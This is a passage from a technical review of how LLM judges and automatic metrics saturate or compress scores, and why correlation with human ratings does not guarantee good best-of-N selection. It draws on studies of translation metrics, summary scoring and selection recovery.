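Nearly flat curves are harder to interpret, because small differences in score can still be reliable. Suppose the better of two outputs scores Δ higher on average, and each score varies around its average with standard deviation σ. If the variation is normal and independent, the better output scores higher with probability

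Φ(Δ / (σ√2))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 0.1, this is 92 percent if σ is 0.05 and 56 percent if σ is 0.5. A narrow range of scores is therefore a warning sign, but only a comparison with human ratings can show whether the evaluator still ranks outputs correctly.

### Full marks and favourite numbers

The simplest cause of saturation is that the scale has a maximum. Once a good answer gets 5 out of 5, a better one can't score higher. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 of its own responses to problems in mathematics, science, code, chat and instruction-following, and changed only the numerical scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum score 78.9 percent of the time.

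Many of those top scores were probably right, since an answer to a mathematics problem can be fully correct. That explanation is weaker for the average score of 97.4 percent of the maximum on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult chat prompts where judges assess qualities such as helpfulness. Finer scales barely helped. The average was 93.3 percent on a scale from 0 to 100 and 93.9 percent on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

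Judges also favour certain numbers. When Kim and colleagues set the scale to run from 6.2 to 7.2, GPT-5-mini gave a 7.0 in 58.5 percent of cases. A 7.0 converts to 80 on a scale of 0 to 100, whereas the model's usual 5 out of 5 converts to 100. The responses hadn't changed, so the apparent loss of quality came entirely from the choice of scale. An equally odd scale, from 1.3 to 2.04, distorted scores much less because the judge often gave 2.0, which is near the top.

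The researchers then told the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. They compared converted scores from the 6.2-to-7.2 scale with scores on the 0-to-5 scale. With the instruction, the share of mathematics answers whose two scores differed by more than 10 points fell from 64.8 to 3.2 percent. On Arena-Hard, the share fell only from 97.1 to 71.6 percent. The instruction makes scores on different scales agree more closely, but it doesn't help distinguish between good responses. With it, 95.4 percent of the mathematics answers received the maximum, compared with 72.4 percent when the prompt only listed the permitted scores. An instruction that reserves the maximum for exceptional responses might spread the scores out, but the study did not test one.

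How a judge uses a numeric scale is largely separate from how well it ranks answers. Kim and colleagues also measured how reliably each judge scored correct answers above incorrect ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Gemma-3-4B reached 0.875 and the larger Gemma-3-27B reached 0.879. But changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 shifted the smaller model's converted scores by more than 10 points in 88.0 percent of cases, compared with 51.6 percent for the larger model.

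When a judge uses only a few numbers, many responses tie. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) had judges score each response in pairs where one was labelled as preferred and the other as rejected. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave the preferred response a strictly higher score in only 50.1 percent of pairs, and InternLM2.5 20B in only 16.9 percent. On a longer scale, preferred responses often scored above 8 out of 10, and rejected ones only slightly lower. According to the study, this happens because most responses look strong to a judge that sees them one at a time. A developer choosing the best of several candidates then has to break ties at random or by some other rule.

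Some judges give near-maximum scores much more often than others on the same material. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), several judges scored the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. The scores of two GPT-OSS models covered most of the scale, while those of two Qwen models clustered near 10, especially for the larger Qwen. Since every judge saw the same solutions, the solutions alone can't explain this clustering. The wider spread of the GPT-OSS scores doesn't prove that they are accurate, however.

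### Training on real and random replies

Dialogue evaluators trained to tell real replies from random ones tend to give plausible replies almost the same score. Suppose 90 percent of real replies are on topic and only 2 percent of random ones are. In a training set with equal numbers of each, an on-topic reply is real with probability 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.02), or 98 percent. Training with labels of 1 for real and 0 for random therefore pushes the score of an on-topic reply towards 0.98, whether the reply is dull or excellent. The evaluator may be well calibrated as a detector of real replies, but it is not trained to make finer distinctions of quality.

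Yuan, Wang and colleagues, in *Better Correlation and Robustness* (2023), found that common training losses bunch an evaluator's scores at both ends of the scale. Their own evaluator had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.125 for replies that people rated near either extreme, and 0.073 for replies in the middle half of the human scale. Both correlations are very low, and the one for the middle group would tend to be lower anyway because its ratings vary less. The extreme group also mixes very good replies with very bad ones, so the comparison doesn't show how well the evaluator ranks very good replies alone.

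To supply examples of middling quality, the researchers replaced some real replies with an earlier line from the same conversation. In other examples they kept the reply but shuffled the earlier lines. They also changed the loss to

|error|³ + β |error|⁷

and increased β whenever more than 60 percent of the scores lay in the outer quarters of the scale. Across 17 datasets, the average rank correlation rose from 0.323 to 0.415, compared with 0.373 for the best earlier methods.

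The wider use of the middle of the scale can't by itself explain that gain. Take a group of replies that look alike to the evaluator, of which a share p are real. The score M that minimises the average of |error|ᵏ for the group is

M = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^(1/(k − 1)))

For squared error, k = 2 and M = p. For k = 7, groups with p = 0.90 and p = 0.98 would get scores of 0.59 and 0.66. The scores move away from the top of the scale but stay in the same order, so the rank correlation doesn't change. The improvement must therefore come from the added examples or from some other change in what the model learns.

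### Cautious predictions

When evaluators learn from graded human ratings, training on squared error pulls their uncertain scores towards the average.

Suppose an evaluator predicts as well as its information allows, so that S is the average human score of all outputs that look the same to it. Its errors H − S are then uncorrelated with S, which means that Cov(S, H) = Var(S). The correlation between the two scores is therefore

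ρ = Var(S) / (sd(S) sd(H)) = sd(S) / sd(H)

so the evaluator's scores spread only ρ times as widely as the human ones. The line that best predicts the evaluator's score from the human score has slope Cov(S, H) / Var(H) = ρ². If μ is the average human score, then

E[S | H = h] = μ + ρ² (h − μ)

This is exact when S and H are jointly normal and otherwise gives the best straight-line fit.

With a correlation of 0.44, about what ADEM achieved on its original test set, ρ² is 0.194. Suppose human scores average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. An output that people rate 5 is two standard deviations above average, but the evaluator scores it only 0.39 above on average, at 3.39. An output that people rate 1 gets an average score of 2.61. With a correlation of 0.9, the output rated 5 would average 4.62.

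The curve in this case is a shallow straight line, so the evaluator compresses the whole scale and has no plateau at the top. Its scores are calibrated by construction. Stretching them to match the human range would make each score a worse prediction without changing the ranking. Making the line steeper without losing accuracy requires better information about the outputs.

An LLM judge compresses the scale even if it hasn't been trained on the ratings. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compared several judges' scores with 1,548 human labels for traits of writing such as grammar and cohesion. For each extra point in the human label, the judges' scores rose by only 0.29 to 0.44 points. With a perfect judge and error-free labels, this slope would be 1. Errors in the human labels flatten the slope, but by the study's calculation, a judge as noisy as a single human rater would still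 have a slope above 0.50.

### Weak essays up, strong essays down

In the largest test of this kind, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had twelve language models grade 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, on its scale of 0 to 1,000. The models' grades averaged 62 points above the human grades for the fifth of essays that humans scored lowest, and 216 points below them for the fifth that humans scored highest.

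On average, these twelve models graded essays 88 points lower than humans did, so the ceiling that affected GPT-5-mini had little effect here. After adjusting for that gap, they scored the weakest essays 150 points too high and the strongest 128 points too low, so they compressed both ends of the scale by similar amounts.

Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect judge. An essay can land in the top fifth because its grader was generous. A perfect judge would give that essay a lower grade, and so would seem to underrate the top group. Sunkavalli treats the ENEM figures as upper bounds because of this effect, which is called regression to the mean.

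Four sets of English essays allowed a fairer check because two trained people had graded each essay independently. Sunkavalli sorted the essays by the first person's grades and compared eleven models' grades with the second person's, so the second person's errors could not affect the sorting. In two sets, all eleven models still compressed the scale. As quality rose, their grades fell relative to the second person's by a median of 0.72 points on a 5-point range in one set and 3.28 points on a 12-point range in the other. The third set showed no compression. In the fourth, a set of long narratives, the models exaggerated the differences by a median of 2.04 points on a 25-point range.

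Compression is therefore common but not universal, and a developer has to test for it on the type of text in question. Sorting outputs by noisy human scores also makes the curve of average evaluator score against human score look flatter than it should, so a second independent human rating is worth collecting.

### Telling good translations apart

Translation offers the clearest evidence about the top of the scale, because specialists mark individual errors. In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) used a system in which a translation starts at 0 and loses 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major one. They called a translation high-quality if it had no major errors and scored above −5.

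The researchers first computed rank correlations with human scores over all English-to-German translations. They then computed them only among translations of the same source text, and finally only for source texts whose translations were all high-quality.

| Metric | All translations together | Same source text | Same source text, high-quality only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.190 | 0.303 | 0.146 |
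| CometKiwi | 0.561 | 0.411 | 0.182 |
| COMET | 0.584 | 0.461 | 0.202 |
| MaTESe | 0.593 | 0.341 | 0.254 |
| MetricX-23 | 0.680 | 0.450 | 0.301 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.716 | 0.481 | 0.326 |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.621 | 0.462 | 0.368 |

Every metric does worse on high-quality translations, but some decline is inevitable because these translations differ less from one another. If the standard deviation of the human scores shrinks to a fraction u of what it was, and the evaluator's sensitivity and noise stay the same, then a correlation of ρ becomes

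uρ / √(1 − ρ² + u²ρ²)

For COMET, with ρ = 0.461, setting u = 0.4 gives a correlation of 0.20. The smaller range could explain the whole decline in COMET's correlation, even if COMET is no less sensitive to differences among good outputs.

GEMBA-MQM's results make that explanation unlikely. Its correlation started at almost the same value, 0.462, on the same translations, so under that explanation it should also have fallen to about 0.20. It fell only to 0.368, which corresponds to u = 0.76. The formula is only a rough guide for rank correlations, but the comparison suggests that the high-quality translations differed in ways that people could see and COMET's scores largely didn't reflect.

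GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 to mark errors, much as the human specialists did. MaTESe also marks errors, and it kept about three quarters of its correlation on high-quality translations, while COMET kept less than half. A metric that marks specific errors may be more sensitive to differences among good translations than one that predicts a single overall rating, although two metrics are not much evidence.

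Agrawal and colleagues also checked how the metrics scored translations in which people found no errors. After converting every metric to a scale with a maximum of 1, they counted a score of at least 0.99 as correct. Nine of the fifteen metrics never scored any of these translations that high. For COMET and BLEURT, the researchers blame training on an older kind of rating that agrees poorly with error counts. Training on squared error could have the same effect, because an evaluator trained that way should give the maximum only when a perfect rating is certain. Missing the maximum does not harm a ranking, so this result mainly matters to anyone using a score to certify that a translation is free of errors.

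The metrics that did use the top of the scale made other mistakes. GEMBA-MQM had the best balance between finding error-free translations and avoiding false alarms, but it often gave perfect scores to GPT-4 translations in which people had found errors. GEMBA-MQM runs on GPT-4, so this may be a bias toward its own output. A metric that gives top scores more freely also risks giving more of them to flawed translations.

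Automatic metrics were poor at distinguishing among good outputs even before learned metrics came into use. In *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG*, Novikova, Dušek and colleagues (2017) studied short descriptions of hotels and restaurants that computers had written from data. For descriptions that people rated as uninformative, word-overlap measures correlated with the human ratings at 0.3 to 0.5. For average and good descriptions, the highest correlation was barely 0.2. People rated 79 percent of the descriptions as good for informativeness, so the measures were weakest on most of the data.

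Later results don't show that newer metrics have solved the problem. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems in the main annual competition for translation metrics. But three older metrics, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore, took the top places for ranking translations of the same text, ahead of the trained metrics that had recently done well. The organisers found this surprising and could not fully explain it.

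The competition wasn't designed to test high-quality translations separately. Its organisers chose source texts that were hard to translate, and people rated translations of only the half on which the systems differed most. Both choices make differences larger and easier to detect.

### Summaries with almost identical scores

*Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) describes saturation at the software company ServiceNow, which used LLM judges to choose a model. Eight models summarised 445 contracts, and an LLM judge scored the summaries on four criteria. On hallucination, where a higher score means less invented content, the best and worst models differed by 0.00225 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.025 for understandability, 0.057 for faithfulness and 0.182 for completeness.

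Results on public data were similar. For summaries of scientific papers, government reports and patents, every model's average hallucination score was at least 9.972 out of 10. Averages for screenshot summaries in ten languages ranged from 9.95 to 10.00.

The hallucination score dropped by about 5 points on average when the researchers had models condense several related documents into 100 words. They attribute this to the judge mistaking omitted details for invented ones.

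To get scores that differ more, the team had GPT-4.1 list each document's facts, questions and entities, and label each fact and question as a main point or a supporting detail. GPT-4.1 then checked every summary against the list. The fact preservation score is

FPS = (main facts kept / main facts in the list) × (1 − supporting facts kept / supporting facts in the list)

A summary that keeps two of four main facts and one of three supporting facts scores 2/4 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.33. The question preservation score (QPS) applies the same formula to the questions a summary answers. The entity preservation score (EPS) is the share of listed attributes, such as dates or settings, that the summary keeps.

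| Model | Completeness (LLM judge) | FPS | QPS | EPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.46 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
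| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

On the contracts, the new scores spread over 0.32 to 0.48 points, which the researchers present as restored discrimination. Much of that spread comes from GPT-4o, and without it the range is between 0.11 and 0.18. The old completeness scores were compressed, but their averages over 445 documents already ranked the models in the same order as FPS and QPS, apart from ties, and in almost the same order as EPS. A team that used completeness would also have picked GPT-4.1-mini.

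The screenshot data differed. Of the eight models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest completeness score but the lowest QPS, because the formula penalises answers to secondary questions. This penalty may suit readers who want a brief summary but frustrate those who need the details. A summary that keeps every main and supporting fact has an FPS of zero. Human-written summaries came last on QPS and second to last on FPS and EPS. Either seven of the eight models write better summaries than people do, or the new scores reward something that people don't aim for.

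Fahimi and colleagues show that the hallucination score can't help anyone choose among these models, but their data don't establish that the replacement scores are more useful for this. Scores can vary widely between models because of qualities that readers don't care about. They have no human preferences to settle the question, and they name collecting them as the next step.

### When outputs really are equal

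Compressed scores may also be correct. If eight models all produce summaries without invented content, a judge should give them all full marks on hallucination, and a metric that separates them is measuring something else or adding noise.

Some of the compression comes from the outputs. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, had language models grade translations and summaries from 1 to 5. For references written by people, three judges' average scores were 4.31 to 4.42, with standard deviations of 0.61 to 0.72. For outputs from real systems, the same judges' averages were 3.32 to 3.68, with standard deviations of 1.03 to 1.41. These judges could use the lower part of the scale when the outputs warranted it.

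That comparison shows that the judge doesn't give high scores to everything, but its scores could still saturate, because a judge can recognise bad system outputs and still be unable to tell good ones from excellent ones. The two sets of outputs also came from different datasets, so quality wasn't the only difference between them.

Ties in human ratings support the objection more directly. In the data that Agrawal and colleagues used, between 19.1 and 63.2 percent of translations had no errors, depending on the dataset. In the dataset with the highest share, two translations picked at random would both be error-free 40 percent of the time, and an evaluator should score such a pair equally. Novikova and colleagues give the example of two descriptions that people both rate 6 out of 6, while BLEU scores one 0.98 and the other 1.0. For one restaurant dataset, only one word-based measure predicted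 the order of informativeness ratings better than chance, but all of them did after the automatic scores were rounded to the human scale.

But equally good outputs can't explain all of the evidence. GEMBA-MQM's correlation of 0.368 with human ratings of high-quality translations would be impossible if people had rated them all the same, and COMET's correlation on the same texts was much lower. The low scores for Llama 70B and InternLM2.5 20B on preferred responses are more ambiguous, because annotators may have to choose one response in a pair even when both are equally good.

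Human scores may also stop rising. An error count can't fall below zero, so a plain translation and an elegant one tie if both are accurate. Agrawal and colleagues note that their specialists rated each translation separately and might have rated them differently side by side. A researcher could test whether tied outputs are equally good by showing such pairs to several people and checking whether they agree on a favourite more often than they would by chance.

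## Choosing among candidates: why agreement on average is not enough

Best-of-N selection is a simple way to get better responses from a language model. The model writes N candidate responses to one prompt, an evaluator scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a recalibration that preserves the order can't change which response is selected. Landesberg (2026) proves this as a lemma in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*.

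The argument that calibration is irrelevant to selection only covers corrections that treat equal scores equally. Calibration describes only the average quality of outputs with a given score, and those outputs may answer different prompts or be different kinds of answer to the same prompt.

### Two calibrated evaluators that choose badly

Suppose people score three responses to an easy question 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and three responses to a hard question 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. An evaluator gives 0.8 to every response to the easy question and 0.3 to every response to the hard one. Each score equals the average human score of the responses that received it, so the evaluator is perfectly calibrated. Its correlation with the human scores is 0.95. But using it to pick the best response to either question is no better than picking at random, because all three candidates have the same score.

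A different evaluator overrates long answers and underrates terse ones. At every score, half of the answers are terse, with a quality 0.1 above their score, and half are long, with a quality 0.1 below it. Answers that score 0.8 therefore have a quality of 0.9 if they are terse and 0.7 if they are long. Their average quality is 0.8, so this evaluator is calibrated too. But given a terse answer that scores 0.75 and a long one that scores 0.80, it picks the long one, even though the long answer's quality is 0.70 and the terse answer's is 0.85.

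No function of the score alone can fix this, because it would have to rank 0.75 above 0.80 and would then choose wrongly between two terse answers with those scores. A correction that also uses length, adding 0.1 to the scores of terse answers and subtracting 0.1 from those of long ones, picks the right answer.

For selection, then, calibration has to hold within each prompt and for each type of response:

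E[H | S = s, prompt x, type t] = s

The evaluator that overrates long answers fails this test. The one that scores by question also fails if the answers it scores equally differ in some recognisable way that is related to quality, such as whether they show their working. When an evaluator passes, a candidate's score is its expected quality given its prompt and type, so the candidate with the highest score has the highest expected quality. How useful this is depends on how finely the types divide the responses.

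The differences in quality behind a shared score are called grouping loss. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, work with predicted probabilities and split the expected loss into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

With squared error, the grouping loss at a given score is the variance of the true probabilities among the cases that received it. If quality in the example above means the probability that an answer is right, the grouping loss at a score of 0.8 is 0.1², or 0.01. *Beyond calibration* (2022) proves that a perfect or an invertible recalibration leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

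Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no decisions, recalibrating the score and then applying the right cut-off gives the best decisions possible from the score alone, and that the remaining avoidable loss comes from grouping. With a cut-off of 0.75, a user should accept the terse answers scored 0.8 and reject the long ones, but both have the same score. The theorems don't cover choosing among several candidates, although the terse and long answers show that the same problem arises there. The researchers suggest multicalibration as a remedy, which calibrates scores within many overlapping groups at once and takes fewer resources than retraining the model.

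### Agreement about prompts and agreement about responses

We can split any set of scores into a part that belongs to the prompt and a part that belongs to the response. The prompt's part is the average score of its candidates, and the response's part is its distance from that average. Let B be the share of the variance that lies between prompts and W = 1 − B the share within them, with subscripts for the evaluator's scores S and the human scores H. The overall correlation is then

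r = r_between √(B_S B_H) + r_within √(W_S W_H)

Here r_between is the correlation between the two sets of prompt averages, and r_within, the within-prompt correlation, is the correlation between the two sets of deviations from those averages. Candidates for the same prompt share its average, so only the deviations can affect which one wins. The evaluator that scored by question had no variance within prompts, so its correlation of 0.95 came entirely from the term for prompt averages.

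Prompt averages can inflate the overall correlation more in some datasets than in others. In Landesberg's main set of chat responses, 81 percent of the variance in the quality labels lies between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski report 26 percent for the human ratings in HelpSteer, another set of chat responses, and almost none for its successor, HelpSteer2. A correlation of 0.5 on HelpSteer2 is therefore much better evidence that an evaluator can choose among candidates than the same correlation on Landesberg's data.

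Prompt averages matter when selecting responses across prompts. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's pooled test of six reward models, better choices of how many responses to select for each prompt could have raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.36 to 0.48 points without changing the order within any prompt. Perfecting that order as well would have added at most another 0.055 points.

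### Measuring the choice itself

The most direct test of an evaluator is the quality of what it picks. Recovery compares its picks with random and perfect selection:

recovery = (quality of picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best candidates − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over all prompts. Recovery is 0 percent for an evaluator that does no better than chance and 100 percent for one that always picks the best candidate. Top-1 accuracy is how often the evaluator picks the best candidate, and the tie rate is the share of candidate pairs that it scores equally.

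Landesberg gives the example of four candidates worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick is worth 0.7425 on average, so selection can gain at most 0.1575. The table shows what different evaluators would achieve on these candidates.

| Evaluator's ranking | Expected quality of pick | Recovery | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four correct | 0.90 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| Best on top, other three reversed | 0.90 | 100% | 3 of 6 |
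| Best and second-best tied, rest correct | 0.80 | 37% | 5 of 6 |
| All four tied | 0.74 | 0% | 0 of 6 |
| Best and second-best swapped, rest correct | 0.70 | −27% | 5 of 6 |

An evaluator can order five of the six pairs among four candidates correctly and still do worse than chance, if its one mistake is to rank the only good candidate second. Another can get half of the pairs wrong and still pick the best candidate, if all its mistakes are among the other three. How much a mistake matters depends on where in the ranking it falls and on how far apart the candidates are in quality.

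In one idealised case, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. Suppose evaluator and human scores are jointly normal within a prompt, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, with correlation ρ and no ties. A candidate with evaluator score s then has an expected human score of ρs. The candidate with the highest evaluator score therefore has an expected human score of ρ times the expected maximum of N normal scores, while the best candidate's expected human score is that maximum. Recovery is the ratio of the two, which is ρ, so an evaluator with a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 should have a recovery of 27 percent, whatever the number of candidates.

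### Four candidates for 5,000 prompts

Landesberg tested an LLM judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from anonymous chatbots. Each prompt had four serious candidate responses. Three came from Llama-3.3-70B, one of them under a different system prompt, and the fourth from a larger Llama model. GPT-5 rated each response from 0 to 100 and returned only the number.

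| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Overall correlation | 0.47 |
| Within-prompt correlation | 0.27 |
| Tie rate | 67% |
| Agreement with the labels on untied pairs | 67.6% |
| Top-1 accuracy | 31.6% |
| Recovery | 21.0% |

When one of four candidates is best, a random pick finds it 25 percent of the time, so the judge's 31.6 percent is a small improvement. Returning the judge's picks would give about a fifth of the benefit of perfect selection.

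Prompt averages accounted for 74 percent of the variance in the judge's scores and 81 percent of the variance in the labels. The formula for the overall correlation then gives a contribution of about 0.41 from prompt averages and 0.06 from differences between candidates. A judge that could not rank responses to the same prompt could therefore have reached a correlation of 0.41, which most people would have read as moderate agreement.

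The overall correlation also depends on which candidates are included. The dataset had a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, which the main analysis left out. Including these responses raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0 to 67.2 percent. The judge agreed with the labels on 98.2 percent of pairs containing one unhelpful and one serious response, but it was no better at choosing among the serious ones. Random replies made the dialogue evaluators of the 2010s look good in the same way. A developer whose model rarely writes such bad responses would learn little from the higher figures.

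Five other judges scored a shared sample of 500 of the prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Tie rate | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 24.8% | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 57.8% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 55.2% | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 60.7% | 18.6% |

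Every judge's overall correlation exceeds its within-prompt correlation. For all five, recovery stays within six percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the idealised calculation predicts. But the overall correlation ranks the judges in the same order as recovery does, while the within-prompt correlation swaps two of them. A developer who used the overall correlation only to pick a judge from this list would therefore have chosen well. However, an overall correlation of 0.47 would not have shown that selection with that judge was worthwhile.

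The idealised calculation is less accurate elsewhere. On 300 prompts from RewardBench 2, where one of four responses is right, a within-prompt correlation of 0.63 went with a recovery of 86.7 percent. Landesberg also gives thresholds, including a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 for 25 percent recovery and 0.42 for 50 percent. The main result doesn't fit these thresholds, since GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 but recovered only 21.0 percent, so it is safer to measure recovery directly.

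Landesberg also tested the lemma about recalibration by fitting an isotonic curve, which never goes down, from each judge's scores to the labels. On average, this raised the overall correlation by about 23 percent of its value and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points. Recovery may have changed because an isotonic curve can have flat stretches, which create new ties.

When the correction also used the length of the response, the overall correlation rose by 38 percent and recovery by 2.6 points, but agreement with the labels on untied pairs fell by 3.7 points. Landesberg's explanation is that length broke many ties, which helps selection a little even if length is a poor guide to quality. A correction by type can therefore change the winner, as it did for the terse and long answers, but it helps only if responses of different types differ in quality at the same score.

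The labels are quality scores that came with the dataset. Landesberg took them as given and calls them proxies for true quality. The results therefore measure agreement with those scores and may not carry over to what a reader would prefer.

The candidates are also unusual, because developers normally draw all N from one model with one prompt. Landesberg tried this on 24 prompts, with Llama-3.3-70B as the writer, GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and GPT-5.2's scores as the labels. The overall correlation was 0.70, the within-prompt correlation was 0.29 and recovery was 2.2 percent. Twenty-four prompts are far too few to estimate recovery, but the gap between the two correlations is consistent with the main study.

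### Breaking ties

Ties are an obvious possible cause of GPT-5's low recovery. Its scores took only about 20 different values, and in 99 percent of cases at least two candidates shared the top score, so the choice between them was random. The labels tied on only 16.1 percent of pairs.

This damage comes from GPT-5 bunching its scores on a few values, and the number of available values explains little of it. In a simulation that held the judge's underlying noise fixed, rounding continuous scores to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6 to 54.9 percent, while rounding to five levels lowered it to 40.8 percent. A judge that spread its scores evenly over 20 values would produce far fewer ties than GPT-5 did.

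One remedy is to show the judge two responses together and ask which is better. Landesberg did this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs and compared its choices with those implied by the scores GPT-5 gave each response separately. The tie rate fell from 59.8 to 3.9 percent, and recovery rose from 21.1 to 61.2 percent. On the 3,662 pairs where the separate scores had tied but the labels had not, the direct comparison was right 78.5 percent of the time, so GPT-5 could evidently detect many differences that its scores did not reflect. Both recovery figures are higher than they would be on serious candidates alone, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response.

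Choosing among four responses is harder than choosing between two, and pairwise comparison lost its advantage with four. On 100 prompts with four candidates each, GPT-4.1-mini achieved a recovery of 26.2 percent when it scored each candidate separately and 12.3 percent when it compared all six pairs, which used more than twice as many tokens. When the comparisons were limited to the same number of tokens as the scores, recovery was 14.5 percent. On 40 prompts, GPT-5 achieved 79.8 percent with separate scores, 68.6 percent with all six comparisons and 73.2 percent with the token-limited comparisons.

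These samples are small, and GPT-5's 79.8 percent is so far above its 21.0 percent in the main study that the two tests are hard to compare. In another analysis of the main data, by contrast, combining the available comparisons for 3,741 prompts raised recovery from 20.7 to 51.3 percent, but almost none of those prompts had all six comparisons. It is therefore still unclear whether pairwise judging helps with four candidates.

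A developer can also keep separate scores and make them finer. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) uses the probability a judge assigns to each possible score. Suppose a judge puts 60 percent on an 8 and 40 percent on a 9 for one response, and 60 percent on an 8 and 40 percent on a 7 for another. The most likely score is 8 for both, but the means are 8.4 and 7.6. The study found that the mean works better than the most likely score, which often produces ties and misses slight preferences.

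Averaging several sampled scores has a similar effect and doesn't require access to the probabilities. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026) had GPT-5.4 score each response in RewardBench 2 eight times. Averaging the eight scores instead of using a single score cut the tie rate from 20.4 to 4.5 percent and raised accuracy in finding the right response out of four from 71.7 to 81.5 percent, at five times the cost.

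Part of that gain comes from the scoring rule, which counts any tie as a failure. If all the ties were between the right response and one other, breaking them at random would lift the two accuracies to about 82 and 84 percent, and the gain would shrink from ten points to two. Removing ties helps only to the extent that the judge's finer scores agree with the labels. Landesberg broke ties at random in a similar test on 500 prompts. Averaging five scores per response reduced the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99 to 29 percent, but accuracy rose only from 48.4 to 51.4 percent.

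### What a correlation can guarantee

Landesberg's results describe particular judges, whereas Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, asks what a reported correlation guarantees about any evaluator that has it. The title refers to John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6 percent correct. Critics pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been 98.2 percent correct.

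Viola measures the harm from a bad choice as regret, which is the quality of the best candidate minus the quality of the one picked, averaged over prompts. The guarantee of a correlation is the largest regret possible for any evaluator with at least that correlation. In one constructed example with three candidates and three tasks, two evaluators each have a correlation of 0.954 with the true qualities. One picks the best candidate on two of the tasks and has a regret of 0.067. The other never picks the best candidate and has a regret of 0.200.

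A short calculation shows why the number of candidates matters so much. Suppose each of T prompts has K candidates, each with a quality between 0 and 1.

1. Numbers between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 1/4, so the KT qualities have a total squared deviation of at most KT/4. An evaluator with correlation r, once rescaled to fit them as well as possible, leaves a share 1 − r² of that as squared error.
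2. To make the evaluator pick a candidate that is g worse than the best, its scores for the two only have to meet in the middle, with the tie going the wrong way. Each score is then off by g/2, which adds g²/2 to the squared error.
3. If this happens on every prompt, the squared error is at least Tg²/2. It can't exceed KT(1 − r²)/4, so g ≤ √(K(1 − r²)/2).

For a correlation of 0.99, this limits the regret to 0.20 with four candidates and to 0.56 with 32. In a larger set, the evaluator can score more candidates accurately and still get the winner wrong.

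Viola sharpens this bound and proves that a correlation of r guarantees nothing about regret unless 1 − r² is below 2.92/K. With four candidates, any correlation up to 0.633 is compatible with the worst possible regret, and with ten candidates the threshold is 0.853. Landesberg's judge has a correlation of 0.47 on four candidates, well below the 0.633 threshold.

Viola also shows that if r² is no larger than the share of the variance in quality that lies between prompts, an evaluator with that correlation could still choose the worst candidate for every prompt. It can reach that correlation by scoring every candidate at the average quality for its prompt. Adding a tiny bonus to the worst candidate then gives that candidate the top score and hardly changes the correlation. In Landesberg's data the share is 81 percent, so even a correlation of 0.90 would not rule this out.

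This result is cautious because the guarantee has to cover every evaluator with a given correlation, including ones that nobody would build. GPT-5.2, for example, has a correlation of 0.87, which is below 0.90, yet it recovered 69.4 percent of the possible gain. Viola also simulated evaluators with random errors on nine published tables of results. The guaranteed limit was 31 times the actual regret when the errors were large and 180 times when they were small. An evaluator with a weak guarantee may still choose well, so its choices are worth measuring directly.

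Viola then examined real evaluators choosing among 32 candidates, using a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. The benchmark covers general knowledge, science, mathematics, code and instruction-following. Each question has 32 answers from the same language model, and every answer is checked automatically. The researchers left out questions whose answers were all right or all wrong, since no evaluator could affect the result there.

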